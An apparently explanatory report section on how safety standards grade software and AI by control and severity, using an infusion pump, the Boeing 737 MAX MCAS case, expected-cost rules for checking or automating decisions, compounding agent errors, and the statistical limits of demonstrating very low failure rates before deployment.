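The hospital pump described earlier shows how the index falls as software has less control. Hospitals do not work to a military standard, but the categories apply easily to the pump. Suppose pumping too fast could kill the patient, so the severity is Catastrophic in every case and only the software's job changes.

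In the first design, the software calculates a rate and starts the pump, and nothing checks the result. This design is in category 1, which gives index 1.

In the second design, a separate device blocks any rate above 20 millilitres an hour. The software still controls the pump, but an independent mechanism can now intervene, so the software moves to category 2. The index stays at 1. The limiter makes a death less likely, but it is the only safeguard against a software error, and at this severity a single safeguard doesn't change the index. If the worst outcome were a permanent partial disability, which is classed as Critical, the limiter would move the index from 1 to 2, a less serious grade.

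The limiter also covers only some errors. If the doctor orders a rate of 5, it stops a rate of 50 but allows 15. If 15 could kill a frail patient, the software is still in category 1 for that error. The control category therefore depends on the hazard as well as the software, and one program can have several categories.

In the third design, the software recommends a rate and a nurse enters it. This design fits category 3, and index 2, if several independent safeguards remain, such as a comparison with the prescription and the pump's hard limit. If the nurse just copies the number and there is no other check, the design belongs in a stricter category.

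An analyst under pressure to save work might argue for category 4, which would give index 3. The standard's wording counts against this, because category 4 covers "safety-related" information, a term the standard restricts to Marginal and Negligible harm. But the matrix also has an entry for category 4 at Catastrophic severity, which would have no use if the definition applied strictly. Because of this inconsistency, people will disagree about how to classify a recommendation that could kill somebody.

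In the last design, the software only records the dose. It gets index 5 if nobody uses the record to decide on treatment. But if the night nurse checks the record to see whether the patient has already had the drug, a missing entry could lead to a second dose, so the software belongs in at least category 4.

| The software's job | Control category | Index if an error could kill | Index if the worst outcome is Critical |
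|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the rate alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sets the rate behind one independent limiter | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Recommends a rate, with several independent safeguards | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Keeps a record that staff consult | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Keeps a record that plays no part in care | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Taking control away from the software moves some of the demands to whatever now does the checking. The standard counts an item as safety-critical if engineers install it to mitigate a hazard that could be Catastrophic or Critical, so the limiter needs scrutiny of its own. The change is usually still worthwhile, because a limiter compares two numbers, and an engineer can check it far more thoroughly than software that works out doses from a patient's weight, kidney function and other drugs.

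Moving the decision to a nurse is harder to assess. The standard ranks safety measures from most to least effective, starting with removing the hazard, followed by safer designs, engineered devices, warnings, and finally procedures and training. Under it, engineers should avoid relying on procedures and training alone for Catastrophic and Critical hazards. The Department of the Air Force puts the probability of human error in safety-critical work between 0.001 and 0.1, and where human action is a major safeguard, its analysts may not rate an accident as less likely than "Occasional". In the Department of Defense's risk matrix, an Occasional hazard with a Catastrophic outcome is a High risk. A pump whose main protection is an attentive nurse could therefore have software at index 2 and still be a High risk overall.

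### Which edition applies, and what it covers of AI

The 2012 text is still the basis of the standard. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), lists an amended version, Change 1 of 27 September 2023, as the most current, and the Air Force's rules of May 2026 still cite it. The amendment concerned civilian harm, not AI. According to DeLuca and Vega's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)* (2024), it added a definition of civilian harm and a direction to include requirements for reducing that harm when engineers specify a system.

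The gap on AI is well known within the department. In October 2023 Green, a safety specialist, told a defence engineering conference that the standard had no guidance on AI or machine learning (*Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems*, 2023). He quoted the cover letter of a draft successor, MIL-STD-882F, which Air Force staff had written in January 2021. The letter called the existing guidance on these subjects "woefully lacking" and noted that software safety analysis had long assumed deterministic software. The draft was to include a separate criticality index for AI, but both the index and the matrix behind it were unfinished.

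Progress since then has been slow. In October 2024, DeLuca and Vega reported in *MIL-STD-882E* that a technical group had found 62 gaps in the standard. The department had not yet decided whether to revise it, replace it with a non-government standard, or combine the two. If it revised the standard, it planned to publish 882F and then decide what to include in 882G.

A safety engineer can apply the current categories to AI because they describe what the software controls, not how it was built. A neural network that sets the pump's rate on its own is in category 1, just as a hand-written program would be. The step from index 2 to index 1 adds an analysis of the code. That analysis is the standard's strictest requirement, and neural networks may need it most, but it reveals little about them and is less informative than the other requirements.

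Green describes one attempt to fill the gap, by Bruce Nagy of the US Navy. Nagy's guidelines contain fourteen tasks spread over five stages (requirements, architecture, algorithm design, algorithm code and testing), and how many a team must carry out depends on how much confidence it needs in the AI's behaviour. Green also reports proposals to analyse the training data itself for hazards, such as mislabelled examples or missing rare cases.

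The scheme is also hard to apply to AI that acts only through other software. Its control categories refer to authority over hardware, and the standard's definition of monetary loss covers such things as repairs, clean-up, injuries and fines. An agent that sent $20 million to the wrong account would damage no equipment and hurt nobody, so on a literal reading it might have no safety impact and get index 5, the same as the pump's unread record. Anyone using the scheme for such agents would first need to rewrite both scales.

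### Three schemes written for AI

Other bodies have designed schemes with AI in mind. These schemes all grade a system by its role, but they measure different things.

In September 2024, the nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, which is the closest equivalent to the military matrix. It relates the consequence of an AI failure to the AI's autonomy. Software that sorts maintenance reports by itself has high autonomy and low consequence, while a tool that advises operators during an emergency has low autonomy and high consequence. A system that adjusted reactor power unaided would be high on both and would call for the most caution. The paper's shared principles are not binding, and unlike the military standard, it doesn't set a fixed list of work for each combination.

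ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report published in January 2024, classifies AI by the combination of how it is used and how well engineers can assure its technology. For the technology, it uses the same three classes as the draft of IEC 61508. For use, it has four levels. Level A is for AI inside a safety-related system and has two subdivisions, depending on whether the AI can make the function's decisions automatically. Level B is for AI that engineers use only while developing the system. Level C is for AI outside the safety function that can still affect it indirectly. Level D is for AI separated enough from the safety function that it cannot affect it.

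An AI that sets the pump's rate behind a conventional limiter would probably be at level C. The limiter performs the safety function, but the AI's mistakes determine how often the limiter has to act. The two variables exclude severity because ordinary functional safety standards already deal with it. A technical report can only provide information, but its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn the approach into requirements.

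The European Union Aviation Safety Agency classifies AI by how it shares authority with people. At level 1, the AI assists a person, either by adding to what they can perceive (1A) or by helping them decide (1B). At level 2, the person and the AI work as a team, with the AI carrying out some decisions and actions under the person's direction or supervision (2A) or sharing the work more flexibly (2B). At level 3, the AI decides and acts on its own, and a person either can override it (3A) or cannot (3B). The US Army's aviation and missile safety office has considered a similar range of levels, from human augmentation to decisions that nobody can override (Mutuel, 2024, *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*).

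The agency's 2024 concept paper gives guidance only for levels 1 and 2, and in November 2025 the agency proposed formal specifications that build on that guidance. Because the levels do not measure harm, the agency also considers how critical the application is when it decides what a developer must show. A level 1 system that helps a pilot choose a runway may matter more to safety than a level 3 system that dims the cabin lights.

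These schemes differ mainly in how they treat the limiter. Adding one to a pump that runs without human involvement moves the software from category 1 to category 2 in the military standard. It would not change the European level, because the division of authority between people and AI stays the same. The benefit would have to appear in the assessment of criticality instead. An organisation that grades AI only by the amount of human involvement will therefore tend to undervalue mechanical safeguards, and may add a human approver where a simple limit would do more good.

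### When the range of actions grows

All of these schemes grade a system as described at a particular time. The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when the system then changes. Its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was conventional software with no AI. It adjusted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down when the aircraft was climbing at too steep an angle to the airflow.

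Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed, where it could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. After flight tests in 2016 revealed poor handling near a stall at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to cover that case. Control surfaces have less effect at low speed, so Boeing raised the limit about fourfold, to 2.5 degrees. The limit applied to each activation, not to the total, so if the pilots trimmed the nose back up and the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS could push the nose down again a few seconds later.

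The change also removed a safeguard. According to the US House of Representatives transport committee's final report on the aircraft (2020), the original version needed two signals before it acted, a high angle and a high g-force. The g-force condition made no sense at low speed, so Boeing dropped it, and a single faulty angle sensor could then set off the system. In the military standard's terms, Boeing had given MCAS a larger action and removed an independent check at about the same time.

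Boeing had rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two classes below catastrophic on the aviation scale. The rating depended on pilots recognising the problem and correcting it within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the stabiliser's movement but not the sensor failure that might cause it, so the pilots did not face the false warnings and conflicting readings that would come with a real failure. The House committee found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result catastrophic.

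The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation authorities from several countries, concluded in 2019 that Boeing had not updated the certification documents to reflect the changes to MCAS, and that nobody had evaluated it as a complete and integrated function. The US transport department's inspector general reported in 2020 that FAA flight test staff knew of the larger limit, but that key certification engineers said they did not. Faulty angle readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, and 346 people died.

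The larger limit was only one cause of the disaster. Indonesia's accident investigators also listed the dependence on one sensor, wrong assumptions about pilots, the lack of information about MCAS in the manuals, and maintenance errors. But several of these mattered more because the limit had grown. With a movement of 0.6 degrees, pilots who reacted slowly would have had much less to correct.

The repair restricted the system's actions again. The revised MCAS compares two sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and it can no longer move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counteract by pulling on the control column.

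A grade therefore holds only for the range of actions the analysts assumed. If that range changes, the software needs a new grade even if its purpose is the same. The Department of Defense's standard partly provides for this by calling for engineers to reassess the control category of older software when it becomes part of a larger group of systems. The Air Force test centre requires a new risk assessment whenever a system is modified. Such rules work only if people recognise a change as relevant, and some changes look like routine settings. If a hospital raises the pump's hard limit from 20 to 60 millilitres an hour to suit a new drug, the limiter will no longer stop a mistaken rate of 50. For that error, the dosing software has moved from category 2 to category 1, although its code has not changed.

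## When does the cost of errors outweigh the gain from automation?

The engineering grades set how reliable a function must be, but not whether it is worth automating or whether somebody should check the results. People usually answer those questions by comparing expected costs. The expected cost of an error is its probability multiplied by the loss it causes.

### When a check pays for itself

Take a company that uses an AI system to approve customer refunds. Let $p$ be the probability that a decision is wrong and $L$ the loss from a wrong one. Without a check, errors cost $pL$ per decision on average. A check costs $c$ every time and catches a share $d$ of the errors, so the cost per decision becomes $c + (1-d)pL$. This is less than $pL$ when

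$$p \times d \times L > c.$$

If a clerk's check costs $2 and catches 80% of errors, and a wrong refund costs $20, checking pays only when $p$ is above $2 / (0.8 \times 20)$, or 12.5%. If a wrong refund costs $200,000, the threshold falls to 0.00125%, or one error in 80,000. A system that is wrong 1% of the time can therefore handle the small refunds alone, but the company should check every large one. (The 80% is an assumption, and a real company would have to measure it.)

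*Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) uses a similar rule to compare weaker and stronger checks by their extra cost and extra benefit. Suppose a manager's review costs $10 and catches 95% of errors. It costs $8 more than the clerk's review and catches another 15% of errors, so for the large refunds the manager's review is worth the extra cost when $p$ is above about 0.027%.

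*Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) calls $L$ the price of error and uses it to choose between cheap models and accurate ones. It found that on difficult maths questions, reasoning models, which cost more and take longer, were better value once a mistake cost more than one cent, assuming waiting time had no cost. When waiting time was priced at $10 a minute, that threshold rose to $10 per mistake.

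### Letting the system decline

A company can save on checks if the system passes only the cases it is likely to get wrong to a person. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out the best rule for this in pattern recognition. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* states the rule in terms of cost, with the system declining a case when the expected loss from answering exceeds the cost of declining. If a clerk can handle a refund request for $5, the system should pass a $20 request to the clerk when its chance of error is above 25%, and a $200,000 request when that chance is above 0.0025%.

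Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from how the number of declined cases changes with the threshold. If raising the threshold from 4% to 5% makes the system accept another 200 cases, each has a 4% to 5% chance of being wrong, so the owner should expect 8 to 10 more errors. The owner can make this estimate without knowing the correct answers, but only if the system's probabilities are accurate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities are inaccurate, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of case. Inaccuracy is the biggest problem for the large refunds, where the system would have to distinguish a risk of one in 40,000 from a risk of one in 10,000.

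*The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) tested four language models on six kinds of document work common in regulated finance and estimated how much of the output a person would still have to review to keep the remaining errors to 1%. When the tool stated no confidence, a person would have to review all of it. When the tool cited its sources and stated its confidence, the share fell to 49%, and errors stayed within the limit in 17 of 20 configurations. Having the tool also re-read its own work reduced the share to 44%, but errors stayed within the limit in only 16 of 20. Ahuja counts this as a failure of self-checking, although a difference of one configuration is too small to show which version is safer.

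The saving also depends on the task. When the models summarised real company filings, their confidence was barely better than chance at separating right statements from wrong ones. For such work, a reviewer who skips the confident answers may miss errors.

A system can also have two thresholds. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026), a cheap check accepts answers that score above the higher threshold, rejects those that score below the lower one, and sends the rest to a more expensive check.

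### Human or machine?

So far the refund system has had no competitor. Suppose a clerk decides a refund for $5 and is wrong 1% of the time, while the system does it for 10 cents and is wrong 3% of the time. If $h$ and $m$ are what the human and the machine cost per case, and $p_h$ and $p_m$ are their error rates, automation is cheaper overall when

$$(p_m - p_h) \times L < h - m.$$

The system saves $4.90 per case but makes two more errors per hundred cases than the clerk, so it is the better choice as long as an error costs less than $245. If it made fewer errors than the clerk, it would be the better choice no matter how much an error cost, at least on this measure.

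The clerk's errors also change the threshold for declining a case. The 0.0025% threshold for large refunds is correct only if the clerk is never wrong. If the clerk is wrong 1% of the time, declining costs $5 plus an expected loss of $2,000, and the threshold rises to just over 1%. A company that ignored the clerk's errors would set the threshold about 400 times too strict and send the clerk many cases that the system would have decided better. Human error rates can be substantial even in skilled work. Zellinger and Thomson cite an estimate that one adult in 20 experiences a diagnostic error each year.

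Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, made the comparison for the job of detecting failures, where there are two kinds of error. A detector can miss a real failure or raise a false alarm, and the better choice depends on how often failures occur. In the invented example below, a missed failure costs $1 million and a false alarm costs $5,000:

| | Misses | False alarms | Expected cost per inspection, failures 1 in 1,000 | Expected cost per inspection, failures 1 in 100 |
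|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human operator | 10% | 1% | $150 | $1,050 |
| Automatic detector | 2% | 5% | $270 | $448 |

The detector misses far fewer failures than the operator, but when failures are rare, its false alarms cost more than it saves. The break-even point is about one failure in 400 inspections, so the operator could be the right choice at a reliable plant and the detector at a less reliable one.

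People often fail to make this comparison and reject algorithms that outperform humans. One explanation, reported in the Association for Psychological Science's *A Cloudy Future*, is that people prefer whichever method they think has the best chance of a nearly perfect answer, even if it does worse on average. This preference can lead to worse outcomes, but people are sometimes right to distrust the average, because two processes with the same error rate can fail in very different ways.

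### Errors over many steps

An AI agent may need many steps to settle one refund, such as reading the complaint, finding the order and checking the policy. If each step succeeds with probability $s$, the steps are independent, and any error spoils the result, then $n$ steps succeed with probability $s^n$. For 100 steps at 99% each,

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37.$$

The agent fails almost two out of three tasks. To complete 99% of them, it would need an error rate of about one in 10,000 steps.

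Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. If an agent gets each step right with probability $s$, it has an even chance of finishing a task of $\ln(0.5)/\ln(s)$ steps. That is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%, so a small improvement in per-step accuracy gives the agent the same chance of finishing a task ten times as long.

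In practice, however, one error can make later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, named a word at every turn, and asked for the running total. Most models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but in the main test even the best fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. When the researchers put wrong totals in the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes afterwards. The wrong totals did not have this effect on models that reasoned before answering.

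Tasks also differ in difficulty. The research organisation METR measures the length of task an agent can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time the task takes a human. Ord calculated in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that if the risk of failure were the same in every minute of work, the length for 80% success would be about a third of the length for 50%. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that it was only a quarter to a sixth. Ord later concluded that the risk falls as a task goes on.

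Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that this doesn't follow, because a constant risk within each task gives the same curve if some tasks are much harder than others. Zhao also cites a finding that when METR ran an agent on the same task several times, the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if they had been independent. This matters to anyone relying on retries. If an agent succeeds half the time and its attempts are independent, three attempts will produce at least one success 87.5% of the time. But if it always fails on the same half of the tasks, three attempts are no better than one.

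Correcting errors along the way can help much more. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), a system solved a 20-disk puzzle that takes over a million moves. It asked a language model for several answers at each step and made a move only when one answer had three votes. Without correction, the model would have to make less than about one error per 1.5 million moves to have an even chance of solving the puzzle.

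Checks don't have to come after every step. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) gives the expected cost when a perfect check follows every $k$ steps and the agent repeats the whole segment if it finds an error:

$$T(k) = \frac{n}{k}(k + c_v)(1-\varepsilon)^{-k}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of steps, $\varepsilon$ the error rate per step and $c_v$ the work a check takes, measured in model calls. With $n = 100$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $c_v = 0.5$, checking only at the end takes about 275 calls' worth of work, because the agent often has to start again. Checking every step takes about 152, and checking every ten steps about 116.

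An imperfect check can still be worthwhile. Suppose it accepts 20% of wrong steps and rejects 5% of right ones, and the agent retries each rejected step. By the paper's formula, the error rate per step falls from 1% to about 0.2%, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to about 81%. But the agent can retry only the steps it can undo. If a step sends a payment, the check has to come before that step.

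### Where expected cost misleads

Expected cost is an average, and a company may not survive long enough to get the average result. Suppose automation saves $5 on each of a million cases a year, but one case in 10 million causes a $20 million loss that would bankrupt the company. The expected loss is only $2 per case, so automation appears to gain $3 per case. Yet the company has about a 10% chance of going bankrupt each year and a 63% chance over ten years. It would also struggle to show before launch that the rate was one in 10 million and not one in a million. It would do better to set a limit on the chance of ruin and compare costs only among the options that meet it. The FAA's requirement that no single failure be catastrophic, no matter how improbable, is a limit of this kind.

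AI agents can also do well on average and still have some very bad runs. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes Vending-Bench, a test in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went off course, and these rarely recovered. The survey calls independent compounding, the assumption that each step adds its own independent chance of failure, "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law".

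The person who chooses $L$ may also not be the one who bears the loss. Zellinger and Thomson define the price of error as what the organisation deploying the system would pay to avoid one. For medical diagnosis, they multiply an average malpractice payout of $500,000 by the chance that an error leads to a claim and get about $333 (though they also give a rounder figure of $1,000). Their numbers imply that only one error in 1,500 leads to a claim, so the calculation leaves out any harm to the other 1,499 patients.

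Counting the harm to patients can reverse the decision about checking. If 1% of diagnoses are wrong and a $50 second opinion catches 80% of the errors, the second opinion saves the hospital less than $3 per patient, so the hospital has no financial reason to pay for it. If the average error also does $20,000 of harm to the patient, the second opinion prevents about $163 of harm per patient, including the hospital's costs, and is clearly worth having.

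Expected cost is also the same whether errors are spread out or happen all at once, but staff may not have time to reverse errors that happen together. Two hundred clerks will misread the refund policy in different ways, while 200 copies of one model may all misread it in the same way on the same day.

A fault that AI workers share can also make the check on them fail. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models a group of AI workers that vote on an answer and a verifier that can overrule them. In one of its settings, nine workers share a failure in 10% of cases. Each worker is wrong 80% of the time in those cases and 20% of the time in the rest, so the majority is wrong in about 11.6% of all cases. A verifier that is wrong 2% of the time in every kind of case lowers this to 2%. If the verifier is always wrong when the workers share a failure,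 and still wrong 2% of the time otherwise, the error rate is 11.8%, and the company pays for a check that slightly increases errors.

When one language model checks another, their errors seem likely to overlap. Zellinger, Liu and Thomson (2025), in *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention*, found that small and large models tend to make errors on the same questions. They used this overlap to let the small model decline questions that the large one would probably have declined too, which cut costs by 13% on average. But the overlap also makes the large model less useful for catching the small one's mistakes.

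### Simpler schemes

Most organisations don't have good estimates of $p$, $d$ and $L$, and several researchers have proposed schemes that need less information. Dhar (2016), in *When to Trust Robots with Decisions, and When Not To*, plots decisions by cost per error and predictability, which is how much better than random the best current systems perform. An upward-sloping "automation frontier" separates decisions suitable for machines from those that people should keep, so a higher cost per error calls for higher predictability. High-frequency trading is only slightly predictable but is suitable for machines because each error is cheap. Dhar leaves diabetes prediction to people because the systems of the time produced too many costly false positives and false negatives.

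The map applies the expected-cost rule without numbers, and Dhar drew it from experience rather than by measuring where the frontier lies. It can mislead because a system can do much better than random and still often be wrong. Dhar put driverless cars among the most predictable problems but warned that nobody could be sure how they would handle situations they had never encountered. Those situations may account for most of the risk in a task with a high cost per error.

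Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, surveyed Americans on an online work platform about how much they wanted AI to automate 100 tasks. They collected about ten answers per task, half about doing the task personally and half about having someone else do it. People rated each task's difficulty and risk and their trust in the AI, then chose a degree of automation from "human only" to "AI only". No task's average answer favoured full automation, and the most popular choice was a human in the lead with help from AI.

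Willingness to delegate correlated most strongly with trust in the machine's ability, at 0.52 in the personal version of the survey and 0.59 in the other. It correlated only weakly with the impact of a failure, and that correlation was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. People were more willing to hand over the scheduling of an important business meeting than a child's bedtime story, although the meeting carried more risk. The survey is good evidence that people care about more than safety, but it does not show which tasks are safe to automate.

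Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode*, built a scoring rubric from 18 criteria, including complexity, uncertainty, stakes and the need for speed. They recommend full automation for low totals and keeping a person involved for higher ones. They tried the rubric on nine steps from three scientific tasks (growing protein crystals, annotating genomes and digitising biological collections), using interviews with experts. They didn't test the recommendations by automating any of the steps. Two researchers rated each step, and about 20% of their scores were direct opposites, which they settled by discussion.

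Only one step, photographing specimens, scored low enough for automation, yet the researchers had marked it as high-stakes. Selecting the first set of conditions for growing crystals was not high-stakes, but its complexity and uncertainty gave it almost twice the score. Automating the photography may still be right, since a routine step with a very low error rate can have a low expected cost even if each error is serious. But the rubric would have given the same result if an error had been far worse, because high stakes add six points whether a mistake costs $20,000 or $20 million. Enough low scores elsewhere can offset those points. Under the expected-cost rule, by contrast, a loss 1,000 times larger requires an error rate 1,000 times lower. Irons and colleagues accept that some factors may need to override the rest, and suggest that the list may be more useful for showing developers what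 to investigate than for deciding whether to automate.

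## Can a low enough error rate be shown before deployment?

A company that wants to pay out $200,000 refunds without checking them needs an error rate below one in 80,000. An aircraft maker has to keep the rate of each catastrophic failure condition below one per billion flight hours. Both need to know the rate before they rely on the system. The obvious method is to run the system many times and count the failures. A short calculation gives the number of runs required.

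### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The tester wants the value of $p$ at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, which gives

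$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

By the statistical *rule of three*, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after $n$ trials without a failure is about $3/n$, because a system with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all. Showing a rate below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. If the system fails once, it needs about 4,700 trials.

| Requirement | Clean record needed |
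|---|---|
| Boiler cut-off: one failure in 2,000 demands | 6,000 demands |
| Upper limit of SIL 4: one failure in 10,000 demands | 30,000 demands |
| Large refunds: one error in 80,000 | 240,000 refunds |
| Catastrophic aircraft failure: one in a billion hours | 3 billion hours |

Engineers can test the boiler cut-off by simulating demands, since real ones come only once every five years. The aircraft figure can't be shown by testing, because the maker would need 3 billion flight hours before the first sale. That is fifty times the 60 million hours that the fleet of 1,000 aircraft in the earlier example flies in its whole working life.

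The rule also depends on assumptions that are easy to break. Running 1,000 refund requests three times each does not give 3,000 independent trials, because an agent that misreads a request once will often misread it again. The test cases must resemble the real ones in type and proportion, and somebody must recognise the failures. If the clerk who reviews the tests notices only 80% of wrong refunds, 3,000 apparently clean results support an upper bound of one error in 800, not one in 1,000.

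The system must also stay the same. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, advise retesting the affected parts whenever a prompt, policy, model or tool changes, because the earlier evidence may no longer be valid. If a supplier updates the model every month, a company may never collect 240,000 trials of any one version.

### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

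Two papers from 1993 give the standard arguments. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for an average of 10 billion hours before it fails. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure, and one failure gives only a very rough estimate of the rate.

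Butler and Finelli then looked at whether testers could shorten testing by fixing each bug as it appears, plotting the falling failure rate and extending the line. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. They extended that trend and found that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

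Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why testing and fixing a program improves its reliability more and more slowly. The faults that cause frequent failures show up early and programmers remove them, which leaves the faults that rarely cause failures. In their data from a command and control system, nearly 12 times as much testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of use. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so testers can't assume that the program is at least as good as before.

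Redundancy is another possible shortcut, but how much it helps depends on whether the versions fail independently. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, each version is wrong once in a million runs, and the system takes a majority vote once a second. If the versions fail independently, the chance of a system failure in an hour is about one in 100 million, but Butler and Finelli calculate that it could be as high as about one in 100 if they don't. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this can happen even if the teams never communicate, because some inputs are harder for every team.

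Testing can't settle whether the versions are independent enough either. In another of Butler and Finelli's examples, the versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours if they were independent, but they actually do so once in 10 million. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and the engineers might conclude that their system was a thousand times safer than it is. Anyone who has three AI models vote on an answer and multiplies their error rates has the same problem.

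Testing takes far less time when a system makes decisions rarely but can be tested quickly, because the number of tests needed depends on how many decisions it makes while in use. For one decision a day and a tenth of a second per test, Butler and Finelli get 1.3 years of testing instead of over a million. They set this case aside because flight controls take at least ten inputs a second. It is more relevant to AI that makes occasional decisions from recorded data, provided the tester has realistic cases and knows the right answers, both of which are hard to get in the millions.

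### Miles without a driver

Self-driving cars are the best-known attempt to measure a rare harm directly. Kalra and Paddock, of the RAND Corporation, estimated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how far such cars would have to drive to show that they were no more deadly than human drivers. Americans were then dying in road crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three,

$$\frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

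without a death would be enough. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years. To measure the death rate to within 20%, the same fleet would need 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving alone before they released the cars.

Developers gradually released driverless cars anyway, and much of the evidence about their safety has come from cars already carrying passengers. In 2025, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, the robotaxi company, published a comparison covering 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel. They estimated that Waymo's cars had about 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury (confidence interval 39% to 99%) than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. This is good evidence of a benefit, although the company studied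 its own cars and the result depends on how well the human benchmark matches the roads and hours they drove.

The record over 56.7 million miles is much weaker evidence about deaths. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about 0.6 deaths over that distance, so a fleet no better than human drivers would more likely than not cause none. Waymo reported 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025. Even with no deaths over that distance, the record would show with 95% confidence only that the rate was below 2.4 per 100 million miles, a limit more than twice the human rate.

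Larger fleets will pass 275 million miles, but mileage has other limits as evidence of safety. The cars' software changes as the miles accumulate, and a record from Phoenix does not show how the cars will behave on ice. A rate per mile also averages over the whole fleet, so it does not show the risk of many cars failing at once. If a faulty update made every car ignore red lights on the same evening, no one could have predicted it from the previous 100 million miles of data.

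### Adding what engineers already know

Showing that failures are rare seems less difficult if the tester already has some evidence that the program is reliable. An engineer who has read the code, knows the team and has seen similar products succeed has some reason to trust a program before the first test. Bayesian statistics gives a rule for combining this prior belief with the test results.

Littlewood and Strigini used this approach themselves and were pessimistic about it. For an observer with no useful prior belief, the chance that a program which has run for $t_0$ hours without failure will run for another $t$ hours is

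$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without failure, it has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failure. An observer who wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours, but is willing to test for only 1,000, must be almost convinced before the test begins that the system will run that long without failure.

Later researchers considered a more favourable case, in which an engineer is 90% sure that a program has no dangerous fault. The engineer doesn't know how often the program would fail if it had one, and so assumes the rate that makes the forecast worst. After $t_0$ hours without a failure, the chance of a failure in the next hour is at most about $0.04/t_0$, compared with $1/t_0$ for the observer without a prior belief. Getting that chance down to one in a billion then takes about 39 million failure-free hours instead of a billion. If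 the engineer is 99% sure, it takes 3.7 million, which 100 test rigs could complete in a little over four years.

So the method can save a great deal of testing, but nearly all of the saving comes from the prior belief, which the engineer has to justify. According to Littlewood and Strigini, if a team's development method has succeeded all $n$ times, an observer who started with no opinion should put the chance of success next time at $(n+1)/(n+2)$. To be 99% sure on these grounds, the engineer would need 98 earlier programs, all known to be free of dangerous faults and all similar to the new one. Littlewood and Strigini accept that combining several kinds of evidence is better than using one, but expect only a modest improvement.

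The favourable case doesn't apply to most learned components. Nobody believes that a pedestrian-recognition network has a 90% chance of never missing a pedestrian, since its developers have usually measured how often it misses them. A 90% chance of never failing is more plausible for a small conventional program, such as the infusion pump's limiter, because engineers may be able to formally prove it correct.

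An analysis can also be wrong. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) discusses how regulators should respond when expensive analyses that support claims of very low accident rates are so often mistaken. Suppose an analysis gives a rate of one accident in a billion hours, but there is a 1% chance that the analysts overlooked something and the true rate is one in 100,000. The average rate is then about one in 10 million, a hundred times the target, and almost all of it comes from the chance of a mistake. Boeing's assessment of MCAS failed in roughly this way, because of a wrong assumption about pilots.

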